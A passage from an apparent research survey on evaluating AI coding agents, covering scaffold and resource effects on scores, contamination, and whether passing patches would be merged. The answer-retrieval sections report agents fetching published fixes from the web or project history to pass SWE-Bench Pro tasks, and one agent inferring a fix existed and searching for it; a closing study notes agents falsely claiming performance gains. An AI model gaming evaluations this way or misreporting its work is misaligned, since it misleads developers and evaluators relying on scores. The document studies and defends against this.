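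The same agent can also get different results on the same tasks, which adds error to the score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. FeatureBench shows similar variation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenHands solved eight of the lite tasks according to the leaderboard, but Wang and colleagues report six for the same model and agent. The passed rates are almost identical, at 59.6% and 60.0%.

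### Why the scaffold belongs in the score

A score measures the model together with its scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in five scaffolds on all 200 FeatureBench tasks:

| Scaffold | Passed rate | Tasks resolved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 37.1% | 18 | $0.11 |
| Claude Code | 41.1% | 23 | $0.10 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 43.4% | 25 | $0.09 |
| RTADev | 46.1% | 26 | $0.15 |
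| CodeSpec | 49.9% | 28 | $0.16 |

CodeSpec makes the model plan how the parts of a feature will connect, then turns the plan into checks that run while the model writes the code. Its passed rate is 12.8 points higher than that of OpenHands, a difference larger than the sampling error. Its resolved rate is only five points higher, and the unpaired interval for that difference, −1 to +11, includes zero.

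One of the other results looks like a mistake. Wang and colleagues report that mini-SWE-agent resolved 24 tasks in FeatureBench's 100-task fast set, which is part of the full set. It would then have resolved one of the other 100 tasks, while the other scaffolds resolved eight to eleven. The figure of 24 also contradicts their statement that CodeSpec resolved the most, with 17.

Liu and Han found much smaller differences between ready-made scaffolds, none of which was consistently best. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, which consists mostly of bug fixes, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. A typical repeat changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

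Liu and Han could have drawn the wrong conclusion if they hadn't repeated their runs. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 other tasks, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have looked statistically significant on its own. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some pairings of model and scaffold do affect the score. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds. In 34 attempts, the model's response reached the maximum length and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, and 33 of those attempts failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

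The scaffold may matter more on long feature tasks, because the model has more text to keep track of. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 183 FeatureBench tasks with a context window of 47,104 tokens. With the basic scaffold, a run ended when the window was full. The other version shortened old tool outputs and intervened when the model repeated a failing command. The passed rate rose from 10.5% to 19.6%, but resolved tasks rose only from two to three. Lewis built the scaffold and chose a small window, so the gain may not carry over to models with larger windows.

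Even the ranking of models can depend on the scaffold. On SWE-Nexus, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest resolved rate with the Claude Code and OpenCode scaffolds, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 tied for first with Cline.

### Steps, time and tokens

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the step limit by running two models in OpenHands on the lite set.

| Maximum steps | Gemini 3 Pro: passed rate | Gemini 3 Pro: tasks resolved | Qwen3-Coder: passed rate | Qwen3-Coder: tasks resolved |
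|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.9% | 2 | 28.9% | 1 |
| 100 | 43.8% | 2 | 30.4% | 1 |
| 500 | 45.1% | 3 | 38.3% | 2 |

They conclude that both models improve notably from 50 to 100 steps and only marginally after that. This fits Gemini 3 Pro, whose passed rate nearly doubled at 100 steps, but Qwen3-Coder gained 1.5 points from the first increase and 7.9 from the second. Each model resolved just one more task with 500 steps than with 50, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the step limit affects the resolved rate.

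A time limit can have a similar effect. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group, followed five models on 134 tasks for 12 hours. The curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.8's results rises from about 30% after one hour to 51% after twelve. GPT-5.5's curve starts at the same level and reaches about 48%, so even the order of two models may depend on the time limit. Slow servers can also make an agent run out of time while it still has approaches to try.

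Long runs use many tokens, mainly because the scaffold resends the run's history to the model at every step. On the full FeatureBench set, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used an average of 7.5 million input tokens and 34,000 output tokens per task. Gemini 3 Pro resolved nine tasks in OpenHands with an average of 6.2 million input tokens per task, and ten in Gemini CLI, Google's own scaffold, with only 2.5 million.

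Providers usually charge less for text that the model has recently processed, so token counts don't translate directly into cost. Liu and Han calculated from list prices that, with GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number solved. A low token count also doesn't always mean that a scaffold is efficient. In Lewis's experiment, the basic scaffold often used fewer tokens because it stopped before finishing the job.

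### Memory and hardware

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports how much computing resources alone can change a score. Anthropic's engineers ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with six resource allowances. These ranged from a strict setting, in which the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the memory recommended for its task, to no limit at all.

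The score was six points higher without a limit than in the strictest setting. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, but that explains only part of the gain:

- Tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1% without a clear change in the score, because most of the rescued runs would have failed anyway.
- Removing the limit altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four. The agent could now use methods that needed more memory.

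In one task, some models began by installing a large collection of data-analysis packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others implemented the necessary mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. A strict memory limit favours the second approach, so it changes which skills the benchmark rewards.

Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each. Memory may matter more for features that involve large libraries or long test suites. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. It also recommends giving each container a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit, so that a brief spike in use doesn't end the run.

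Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They also allowed eight hours for every task, and the leading models now rarely run out of time.

### What to publish with a score

A reader who wants to compare two scores needs to know how the evaluators produced them. At a minimum, a report should include:

- **The agent:** the exact model, its reasoning effort, and the scaffold's version. Zhou and colleagues note that Claude Code may pass some operations to a different model, such as Claude Haiku, even when the user has selected another.
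- **The benchmark:** its version and the set of tasks. Terminal-Bench's version numbers also tell evaluators what to do after an update. A change in the first number means that they must run the agents again, a change in the second that they need only regrade the old work, and a change in the third that the old scores stand.
- **The conditions:** limits on steps, time, context and output length, along with memory, processors and internet access.
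- **The results:** the number of tasks attempted and resolved, the passed rate, the cost, and the treatment of crashes, timeouts and refusals.
- **The uncertainty:** a confidence interval and at least one repeat of the same configuration.

*GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in the Unreal game engine, follows much of this advice. It lists each pairing of model and scaffold with its reasoning effort, describes the containers, and reports confidence intervals and paired tests. The top four agents scored between 31.8% and 46.4%, but the tests found no significant differences between them, so the paper calls them tied. Company announcements are usually less careful. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) criticises model releases for presenting benchmark gains without confidence intervals.

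None of these disclosures would reveal that a test is faulty. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, therefore proposes a rule for the benchmarks themselves, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Benchmark builders would document how people reviewed the tasks and what was removed, which unstated interface details the tests require, what the builders did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also show a score for those tasks alone.

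Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the overall finding of its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not the label for each task. Without those labels, nobody outside the company can recalculate a model's score on only the tasks that OpenAI considered sound.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it announced a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing the tasks or how it checked them. A company that wants to keep its tasks secret could still publish the results of an outside review and the number of tasks the reviewers rejected.

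## Keeping the answers out of reach

A passing patch is evidence of skill only if the agent worked out the solution itself. Most benchmark tasks come from public projects, so their solutions are usually online. The model may have been trained on the solution, which is called contamination, or the agent may find it during the run, on the web or in the project's version history. These leaks need separate defences, because cutting off internet access doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and a task newer than the training data may still have its solution online during the run.

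### Answers remembered from training

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found signs of contamination as well as faulty tests. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included statements that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

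OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using GPT-5 as the interrogator. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the reference solution and the tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and it could change its approach after each reply. A judging model rated the replies for contamination, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI published one example per model:

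| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The identifier and part of a Django issue's title | The file, the method and the two lines that the fix adds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier and the subject of an Astropy issue | The file, the method, and the exact comment and code that the fix removes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The identifier alone | Details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers |

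The Gemini example is the most convincing, because the prompt revealed nothing about the bug. The other two are weaker than they look. Claude quoted code that was already in Astropy before the fix, so it could have learned those lines from any older copy of the library. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines too early in the method. On a site where people log in with an email address instead of a username, its version would reject them before looking for the address.

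The examples are good evidence that the models had seen some of the projects' code and fixes, but they do not show how much this raised the scores. OpenAI does not say how many tasks were affected or estimate the effect. A model that recalls a fix when questioned by a program that has the answer may not recall it during ordinary work. But partial memory can be enough when a test depends on one unstated name, such as `edit_only`.

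If all 31 of GPT-5.2's successes on almost impossible tasks came from memory, then memory added 6.2 points to the model's score. This is only a rough estimate, because some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, and memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks.

The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference solution word for word. This was one reason OpenAI recommended the benchmark, though it later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks.

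### Answers found during the run

SWE-Bench Pro had a large leak of the other kind. Jain reported it in June 2026 in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Reward hacking means earning a score without showing the ability the test is meant to measure. Cursor had a model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without telling it which runs had passed. The model classified 63% of the successful runs as ones where the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it.

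The agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web in 57% of all runs, and took the fix from the project's history in 9%. Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of the tasks where it retrieved a published fix without that fix. Successes with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score (0.63 × 87.1), so if it had needed the fix every time, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It lost only 14 points, which suggests it needed the fix for about a quarter of those tasks. The 14-point drop is therefore a better estimate of how much retrieval inflated the score than the 63% figure, which is the share of successes that had a retrieved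 fix.

Retrieval can also distort comparisons between models. Cursor repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of similar tasks in several programming languages.

| Model, at its highest tested effort | Ordinary set-up | Restricted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
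| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between those versions came from the open set-up. Composer 2.5 fell from third place to last. Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often, though the GPT models did not show the same increase.

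Cursor used software images made before SWE-bench's maintainers began removing later project history, so current images should leak less. Agents also retrieved answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Jain does not report how often the auditing model was right, but the drops in score do not depend on its judgement. Cursor has an interest in the subject because it promotes its own benchmark, built from non-public code, though its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

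Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had found the same problem a month earlier. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve detected answer retrieval in over 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed for two Claude models.

Agents sometimes work out that an answer exists. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent tried to reproduce a reported bug in a copy of the program that already contained the fix. The bug did not appear, so the agent inferred that someone had solved it and became more inclined to search for the solution. Developers reasonably look for existing fixes too, but a score that includes retrieved fixes is a poor guide to how the agent would do on new features, which have no existing solution to look up.

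Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding agent index in June 2026, the same month as Cursor's report. The index had started in May with a hard subset of the benchmark, which the company replaced with DeepSWE, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The methodology doesn't explain the change. Given the timing, retrieval is a plausible reason, but the company may also have been concerned about faulty tests.

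### Why removed features are more exposed

Suppose the report-saving project has offered CSV export for years, and a benchmark builder creates a task by deleting `export_csv`. Every recent release still contains the function. Hiding everything after the starting point is enough for a task built from an old pull request, because the solution appears only in later versions, but a removed feature is also in the earlier history. If a model was trained on the project, its training data probably also included the function alongside the code that the agent now receives.

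Zhou and colleagues recognised that an agent could install the published package and read the missing code there, so FeatureBench's tasks list forbidden web addresses and warn against looking up the solution. At level 2, where the agent builds the feature without the repository, the instructions also forbid downloading or installing the original project. A program then searches the record of each run for signs that the agent read the source code of installed packages, and flags the run if it finds any.

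These measures don't block internet access and rely largely on the agent following instructions. The search covers a few fixed text patterns, so it can only detect anticipated kinds of access. It can also flag innocent behaviour, because the patterns match any installed Python library, including ones the feature legitimately uses.

Successful copying cannot have been common in February 2026, because an agent that copied the original code would normally pass every test, and the best agent resolved only 12.5% of the tasks. The higher scores of newer models need a closer check for copying, especially because Cursor found more retrieval in newer Claude models.

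### What task dates can show

If contamination raised FeatureBench scores, models might do better on older tasks, which have had more time to enter training data. Zhou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate with the tasks' dates, which run from May 2022 to September 2025, and found little relation. The pass rate varied mostly with the amount of code a task required. They suggest that existing models have had little exposure to the tasks.

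The flat line is weak evidence against contamination. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so its training data probably covers most of the period. If the model had seen nearly all the features, one would expect a flat line. The dates also refer to when developers first added the test file, which may not be when they wrote the feature. The comparison covers only one model, and large differences in task size could hide a modest effect.

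A better test would use models whose training data ends at different times. Suppose model A's data ends in January and model B's in July. If B leads A by five points on tasks from both before January and after July, but by 15 points on tasks from the months between, exposure is a likely reason for the extra ten points. Zhou and colleagues' method could supply tasks for such a test if the features themselves were recent.

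### Recent tasks and separate training data

The most direct defence against contamination is to use only tasks from after a model's training data ends. ExpertCrowd-SWE goes further by using newly written changes to recent code. Restricting tasks by date makes them only slightly less realistic, but the protection is temporary because each new generation of models has later training data. Builders have to keep replacing the tasks, and scores from different editions are hard to compare. FeatureBench's automatic method makes tasks easier to replace, but if a new task is made from an old feature, that feature may still be in the model's training data.

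Another defence is to use different repositories for training and testing, as Du and colleagues did for SWE-Dev. This prevents a model from learning the test projects while it trains on the benchmark's training tasks. It does not undo earlier training, and SWE-Dev is built from popular Python packages that most models have probably already been trained on. Developers could leave the test projects out of all training, but a model that had never seen Django would be less useful, and its score would be weak evidence about the models people use.

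OpenAI recommends a narrower form of separation, in which benchmark builders put their files behind a password and mark them with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets model developers find and exclude them. The password makes the benchmark slightly less open. Adding the canary takes almost no effort, but it works only if every developer filters for it and nobody copies the files without it. Neither measure hides the solution in the original project, which remains public.

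### Sealed history and blocked sites

Evaluators have more control over what an agent can reach during a run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up with no network access. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a looser one that blocks GitHub. The software company Superconductor made a similar change after finding that agents had fetched solutions.

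| Evaluator | Project history the agent can read | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Up to the original issue | None |
| Cursor's restricted set-up | None | Approved package registries only |
| Center for AI Safety | None | GitHub blocked |
| Superconductor | Up to the task's starting point | GitHub blocked |

Sealing the history takes little work and should be standard. Removing all of it makes tasks somewhat less realistic, since developers read old changes to learn why the code looks the way it does. For tasks from pull requests, evaluators can keep most of that realism by removing only the later history. After Superconductor did this and blocked GitHub, it found no sign in the agents' records that any had reached the solution, though two agents, both from Cursor, tried to fetch more history. Tasks built by removing a feature need all of the history removed, because the old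 history contains the answer.

Blocking the internet is a harder trade-off because an agent then can't read a library's current documentation or install a tool it needs, both of which are normal parts of development. Blocking only GitHub preserves most of that, but copies of the answers exist on other sites. One agent in Cursor's study found a site that displayed a task's hidden tests and reference solution. The Center for AI Safety warns that its fixes may be incomplete and that the official software images may still lack them.

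Cursor's compromise of allowing access only to package registries would not be enough for FeatureBench, because those registries distribute the missing code. Evaluators could install the required libraries in advance and then disable network access, or block the tested project's own package while allowing the others.

Artificial Analysis lets agents use the internet, then checks how they used it. Its coding index now includes FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a set of 132 unreleased tasks from open-source projects. A program scans each run and gives it a score of zero if the agent accessed the original pull request or fetched the solution. Claude Opus 5.5 reviews less clear cases, such as when an agent used a copy of the repository. Allowing internet access keeps the working conditions realistic, but the scanner or the judging model can miss a retrieved answer or penalise honest research.

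### Held-out tasks and private code

Evaluators can also keep the tasks secret. SWE-Bench Pro withholds more than half of its tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave held-out test sets more weight in its general Intelligence Index "to prevent gaming". By October, 60% of that index used private test sets or held-out answers, as Artificial Analysis (2026) announced with version 5.

Withholding a task keeps its description and tests out of training data, but if the task comes from a merged pull request, its solution is still public. This is why FrontierCode-AA needs to check whether models retrieved the solutions, even though its tasks are unpublished. A withheld task also becomes less secret with use, because evaluators testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers have to send the task there and trust the developer not to train on it.

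The larger drawback of a secret task set is that outsiders cannot check its grading, so faults may persist for longer. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks because it had the descriptions, tests and reference solutions. Releasing a random sample of the secret tasks would let outsiders estimate the fault rate, but the sample would then have to be replaced.

Private company code, as in Real-SWE, protects best against both leaks, since neither the project nor the solution should be in public training data or on the web. It also doesn't require a sealed environment, so agents can use their tools as they would in real work, which is why Jain prefers non-public repositories. But such code is expensive to license, which limits the number of tasks, and a few companies' systems may not resemble other projects.

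## What a score says about development work

Even if a benchmark has sound tests and no leaked answers, a team deciding whether to give its feature requests to an agent needs to know which abilities the tasks require, how closely those tasks resemble its own work, and whether the patches that pass are good enough to merge.

### Abilities beyond writing a function

Eight of FeatureBench's 24 repositories also appear in SWE-bench. Zhou and colleagues used this overlap to check whether models score lower on FeatureBench than on SWE-bench only because its repositories are less familiar to them.

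| Model | SWE-bench Verified: resolved rate | FeatureBench, shared repositories: resolved rate | FeatureBench, shared repositories: passed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 5.2% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.0% | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 55.4% | 0% | 23% |

All four models could fix most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified but finished almost no features in some of the same projects, so knowing a codebase is clearly not enough to add features to it. The comparison doesn't isolate what makes features hard, however, because FeatureBench solutions are also much longer and face more tests, while SWE-bench Verified consists mainly of simple bug fixes, as Epoch AI points out. Claude's lead over the other three models is also uncertain. A rate of 5.2% corresponds to a handful of tasks, such as three out of 58, and a lead of three tasks could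 easily be due to chance.

Errors such as undefined names and wrong guesses about code in other files help explain why Claude Opus 4.5's attempts failed. Among the remaining failures, the most common was an assertion error, which means the program ran but produced the wrong result. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the requirement documents contain enough information to build a complete program.

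Some of the undefined names may result from how FeatureBench makes its tasks. The remaining code can still call a deleted helper by its old name. If an agent rebuilds the helper under a new name, that call stays broken even if the agent's own code is consistent. This is still a failure to work across files, because the agent could have found the call by searching the project, but the original developers never had this problem.

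RACE-Bench, where agents can read the fail-to-pass tests, compares an agent's work with the developer's in more detail. Liu and colleagues broke each reference solution down into the files, functions and methods it changes and a short sequence of steps, such as "introduce new capability". A file counts as necessary if undoing its changes makes a test fail. A language model then judged how well the agent had understood the goal and which of the developer's steps its patch covered. The table shows the results for mini-SWE-agent, the best of the three agents, which resolved 70% of the tasks with DeepSeek V3.2.

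| Measure | Patches that passed | Patches that applied but failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the goal (out of 10) | 9.26 | 9.26 |
| Necessary files covered | 95% | 75% |
| Necessary functions and methods covered | 84% | 58% |
| Steps covered | 53% | 28% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents understand what a feature is for but struggle to turn that understanding into concrete steps. They point out that, across all runs, coverage falls from 89% for files to 45% for steps. This is weak evidence, because coverage drops almost as steeply in patches that passed. The developer's steps are only one way to build the feature, so a good patch can skip half of them.

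The difference between the two columns is more convincing. Failed patches missed far more of the necessary changes, although the agent had apparently understood the goal just as well. A larger share of their changes also had no counterpart in the developer's solution (33% against 14%). But the goal scoring may be too lenient to reveal misunderstandings. Even failed attempts averaged above nine, and restating a feature request is much easier than foreseeing its effects on the rest of the program.

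### Whether HumanEval predicts repository work

If writing functions were the main skill in feature development, models that do well on HumanEval should also do well on repository tasks. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares the two for ten base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to work as assistants or agents. The table gives the rank correlation between the base models' scores on a short test and the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both tests, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

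| Test of the base model | Type of task | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short functions | −0.39 |
| MBPP | Short functions | 0.09 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | 0.46 |

With only ten models, the 95% interval for the HumanEval correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.3. The true correlation could therefore be zero or mildly positive, so the negative figure doesn't mean that skill at writing functions makes a worse agent. The paper's explanation is that scores on short tests are too close together. The ten models scored between 67% and 86% on MBPP, while the finished models ranged from 39% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified. Later training may also be a reason, because two companies can turn similar base models into very different agents.

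Short tests can still predict agents' scores if the questions are well chosen. *PACE* (2026) describes a method that selects individual items from tests that involve no tools or repositories, and uses a model's answers to estimate its scores on four agent benchmarks. For models left out of the fitting, the average error was under 4%, and the method put about 85% of pairs of models in the right order. It cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. However, the selected items can test skills other than coding, so this result is little evidence of whether HumanEval's total score predicts agents' scores. The method also picks items because they predicted existing models' results, and they might not predict those of a new kind of model.

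### What "feature development" covers

Two feature benchmarks can differ from each other as much as either differs from a set of bug fixes. Shayanfar and colleagues measured this after trying to choose a feature benchmark for their own use. They analysed the reference solutions of 2,487 tasks from FEA-Bench, FeatBench, FeatureBench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, another collection of bug fixes. They describe each solution by its spread, novelty and centrality:

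| Measure | What it describes | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How widely the change extends through the project | How evenly the edited lines divide among files (entropy), and the share of the project's directories involved (radius) |
| Novelty | The balance of added and removed code | Added lines divided by all added and removed lines |
| Centrality | How much the rest of the project depends on the code, and how busy and complex it is | Imports to and from the affected modules, the share of recent commits that touched the files, and the size and complexity of the functions |

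Entropy needs the most explanation. If a patch touches $n$ files and $p_k$ is the share of edited lines in file $k$, the entropy is

$$H = \frac{p_1 \log_2 (1/p_1) + \dots + p_n \log_2 (1/p_n)}{\log_2 n}$$

Suppose a patch for CSV export edits 90 lines in the export module and 10 in the menu. With two files, $\log_2 n$ is 1, so the entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47. If the patch edited 50 lines in each file, the entropy would be 1. A patch that edits a single file scores 0 by definition.

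Entropy alone can mislead, because ten equally edited files also score 1. It can't distinguish neighbouring files from distant ones either, so Shayanfar and colleagues also calculate the radius. They use only the radius for their overall comparison of spread, since most of the bug fixes touch a single file.

If 80 of the 100 edited lines in the CSV patch are additions, its novelty is 0.8. The name is a little misleading, because a long comment raises novelty as much as new functionality does.

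Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures. The statistical procedure separates groups as little as 0.2 standard deviations apart, usually considered a small difference, so these differences alone don't show that the benchmarks have little in common. FeatBench, whose tasks only alter existing functions, fell into the same novelty group as the bug fixes in SWE-Gym Lite. FeatureBench's solutions have novelty scores close to 1 because they restore deleted code. A developer who mostly extends existing functions would therefore learn little from a FeatureBench score, even though both benchmarks are presented as tests of feature implementation.

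Shayanfar and colleagues also ran six agents (three with Claude models and three with Qwen models) on every task, for 14,922 runs in total. For all six agents, successful runs tended to involve changes with lower spread and centrality. This fits FeatureBench's failure analysis, in which agents lost track of connections between files. The association is modest, at 0.14 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and part of it may come from mixing five benchmarks of different difficulty, with FEA-Bench supplying 56% of the tasks.

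Passing patches also need inspection, because they can contain extra code that may be useful integration work or clutter that adds maintenance. On FeatBench, Claude Opus 4.6's passing patches changed more files, lines and functions than the developers' own patches, while on FEA-Bench they were about the same size. This may be because FEA-Bench gives agents the signatures of the new components and FeatBench doesn't, though the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

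A team can calculate the same measures for its own past changes and look for a benchmark with similar values. The match will be incomplete, because the measures leave out how vague the requests were and how much business knowledge they required. Feature benchmarks also omit other kinds of development, such as improvements to existing code that do not add functions, which *SWE-NFI* (2026) tests.

### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

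Passing tests and satisfying a project's maintainers are different standards. The most direct comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, wrote the patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

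The maintainers reviewed each patch in GitHub without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted rate is 50%.

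METR's figures imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 21%. Maintainers would therefore have merged 37% of the patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for the human acceptance rate, the average gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate is 24 percentage points. This estimate depends heavily on the sample of 47 human patches, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 55% to 81%. That range would put the gap between 18 and 30 points, which is large even at the lower end.

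Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, including verbose code and disregard for the project's conventions. They rejected others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed real errors as well as untidy work. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that patches that would have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality.

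METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. This trend is shaky, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only the leading model of each period.

The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review, which a human contributor normally would have. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable patches, and suggests that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models are at least a year old. The tasks are also small, and the human patches in the sample changed an average of 17 lines.

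The best evidence on changes closer in size to a feature is METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier study of 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. METR staff reviewed some of the passing patches and found none ready to merge. Common problems included missing documentation and formatting errors. Larger changes give reviewers more to object to, so the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge may well be wider for features than for bug fixes, but a study of one old model on 18 tasks can't establish that.

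### A benchmark built on maintainers' standards

No one has repeated METR's study with the current models, but one benchmark is designed to include maintainers' judgements in its grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. For each task, the maintainer lists the criteria that a patch must meet. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing one would stop a merge, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Each other criterion that the patch meets adds to the score according to its weight.

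Several of the checks go beyond ordinary hidden tests. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the missing behaviour. Other checks limit which files a patch may touch. When a correct patch uses different names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit. This avoids rejecting a patch over a function name such as `save_csv`, but the model could change a test so much that it accepts a faulty patch.

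One task from a C++ project asks for a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, that handles every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to standard error. The output was correct, but if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line would go to the file. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

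The objection is sensible, but another reviewer might have accepted the patch and left a comment. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had previously merged, so rejecting a patch over one reviewer's objection is a strict standard.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, followed by Grok 4.7 at 28.6%. The same three models had scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6% on the previous version. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of patches that clear them is at least as high as the score and probably higher. The score is therefore not the share of patches that maintainers would merge. Cognition has a commercial interest in the benchmark, and because it keeps the tasks private,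 outsiders can't check whether the blockers are reasonable.

### What happens after a merge

Merge rate is also an imperfect measure of an agent's skill. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on 717 agent pull requests that researchers inspected by hand. Many outcomes depended on the project's workflow or on help from human reviewers.

Merged work can also turn out to be wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) follows 6,774 merged agent pull requests and finds that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for human pull requests in the same repositories. If 10% of the human ones needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. The agent that wrote the original pull request also supplied about 70% of those fixes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 merged patches in which agents had claimed to make a program faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and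 14 changed the program's behaviour in ways the description did not mention.

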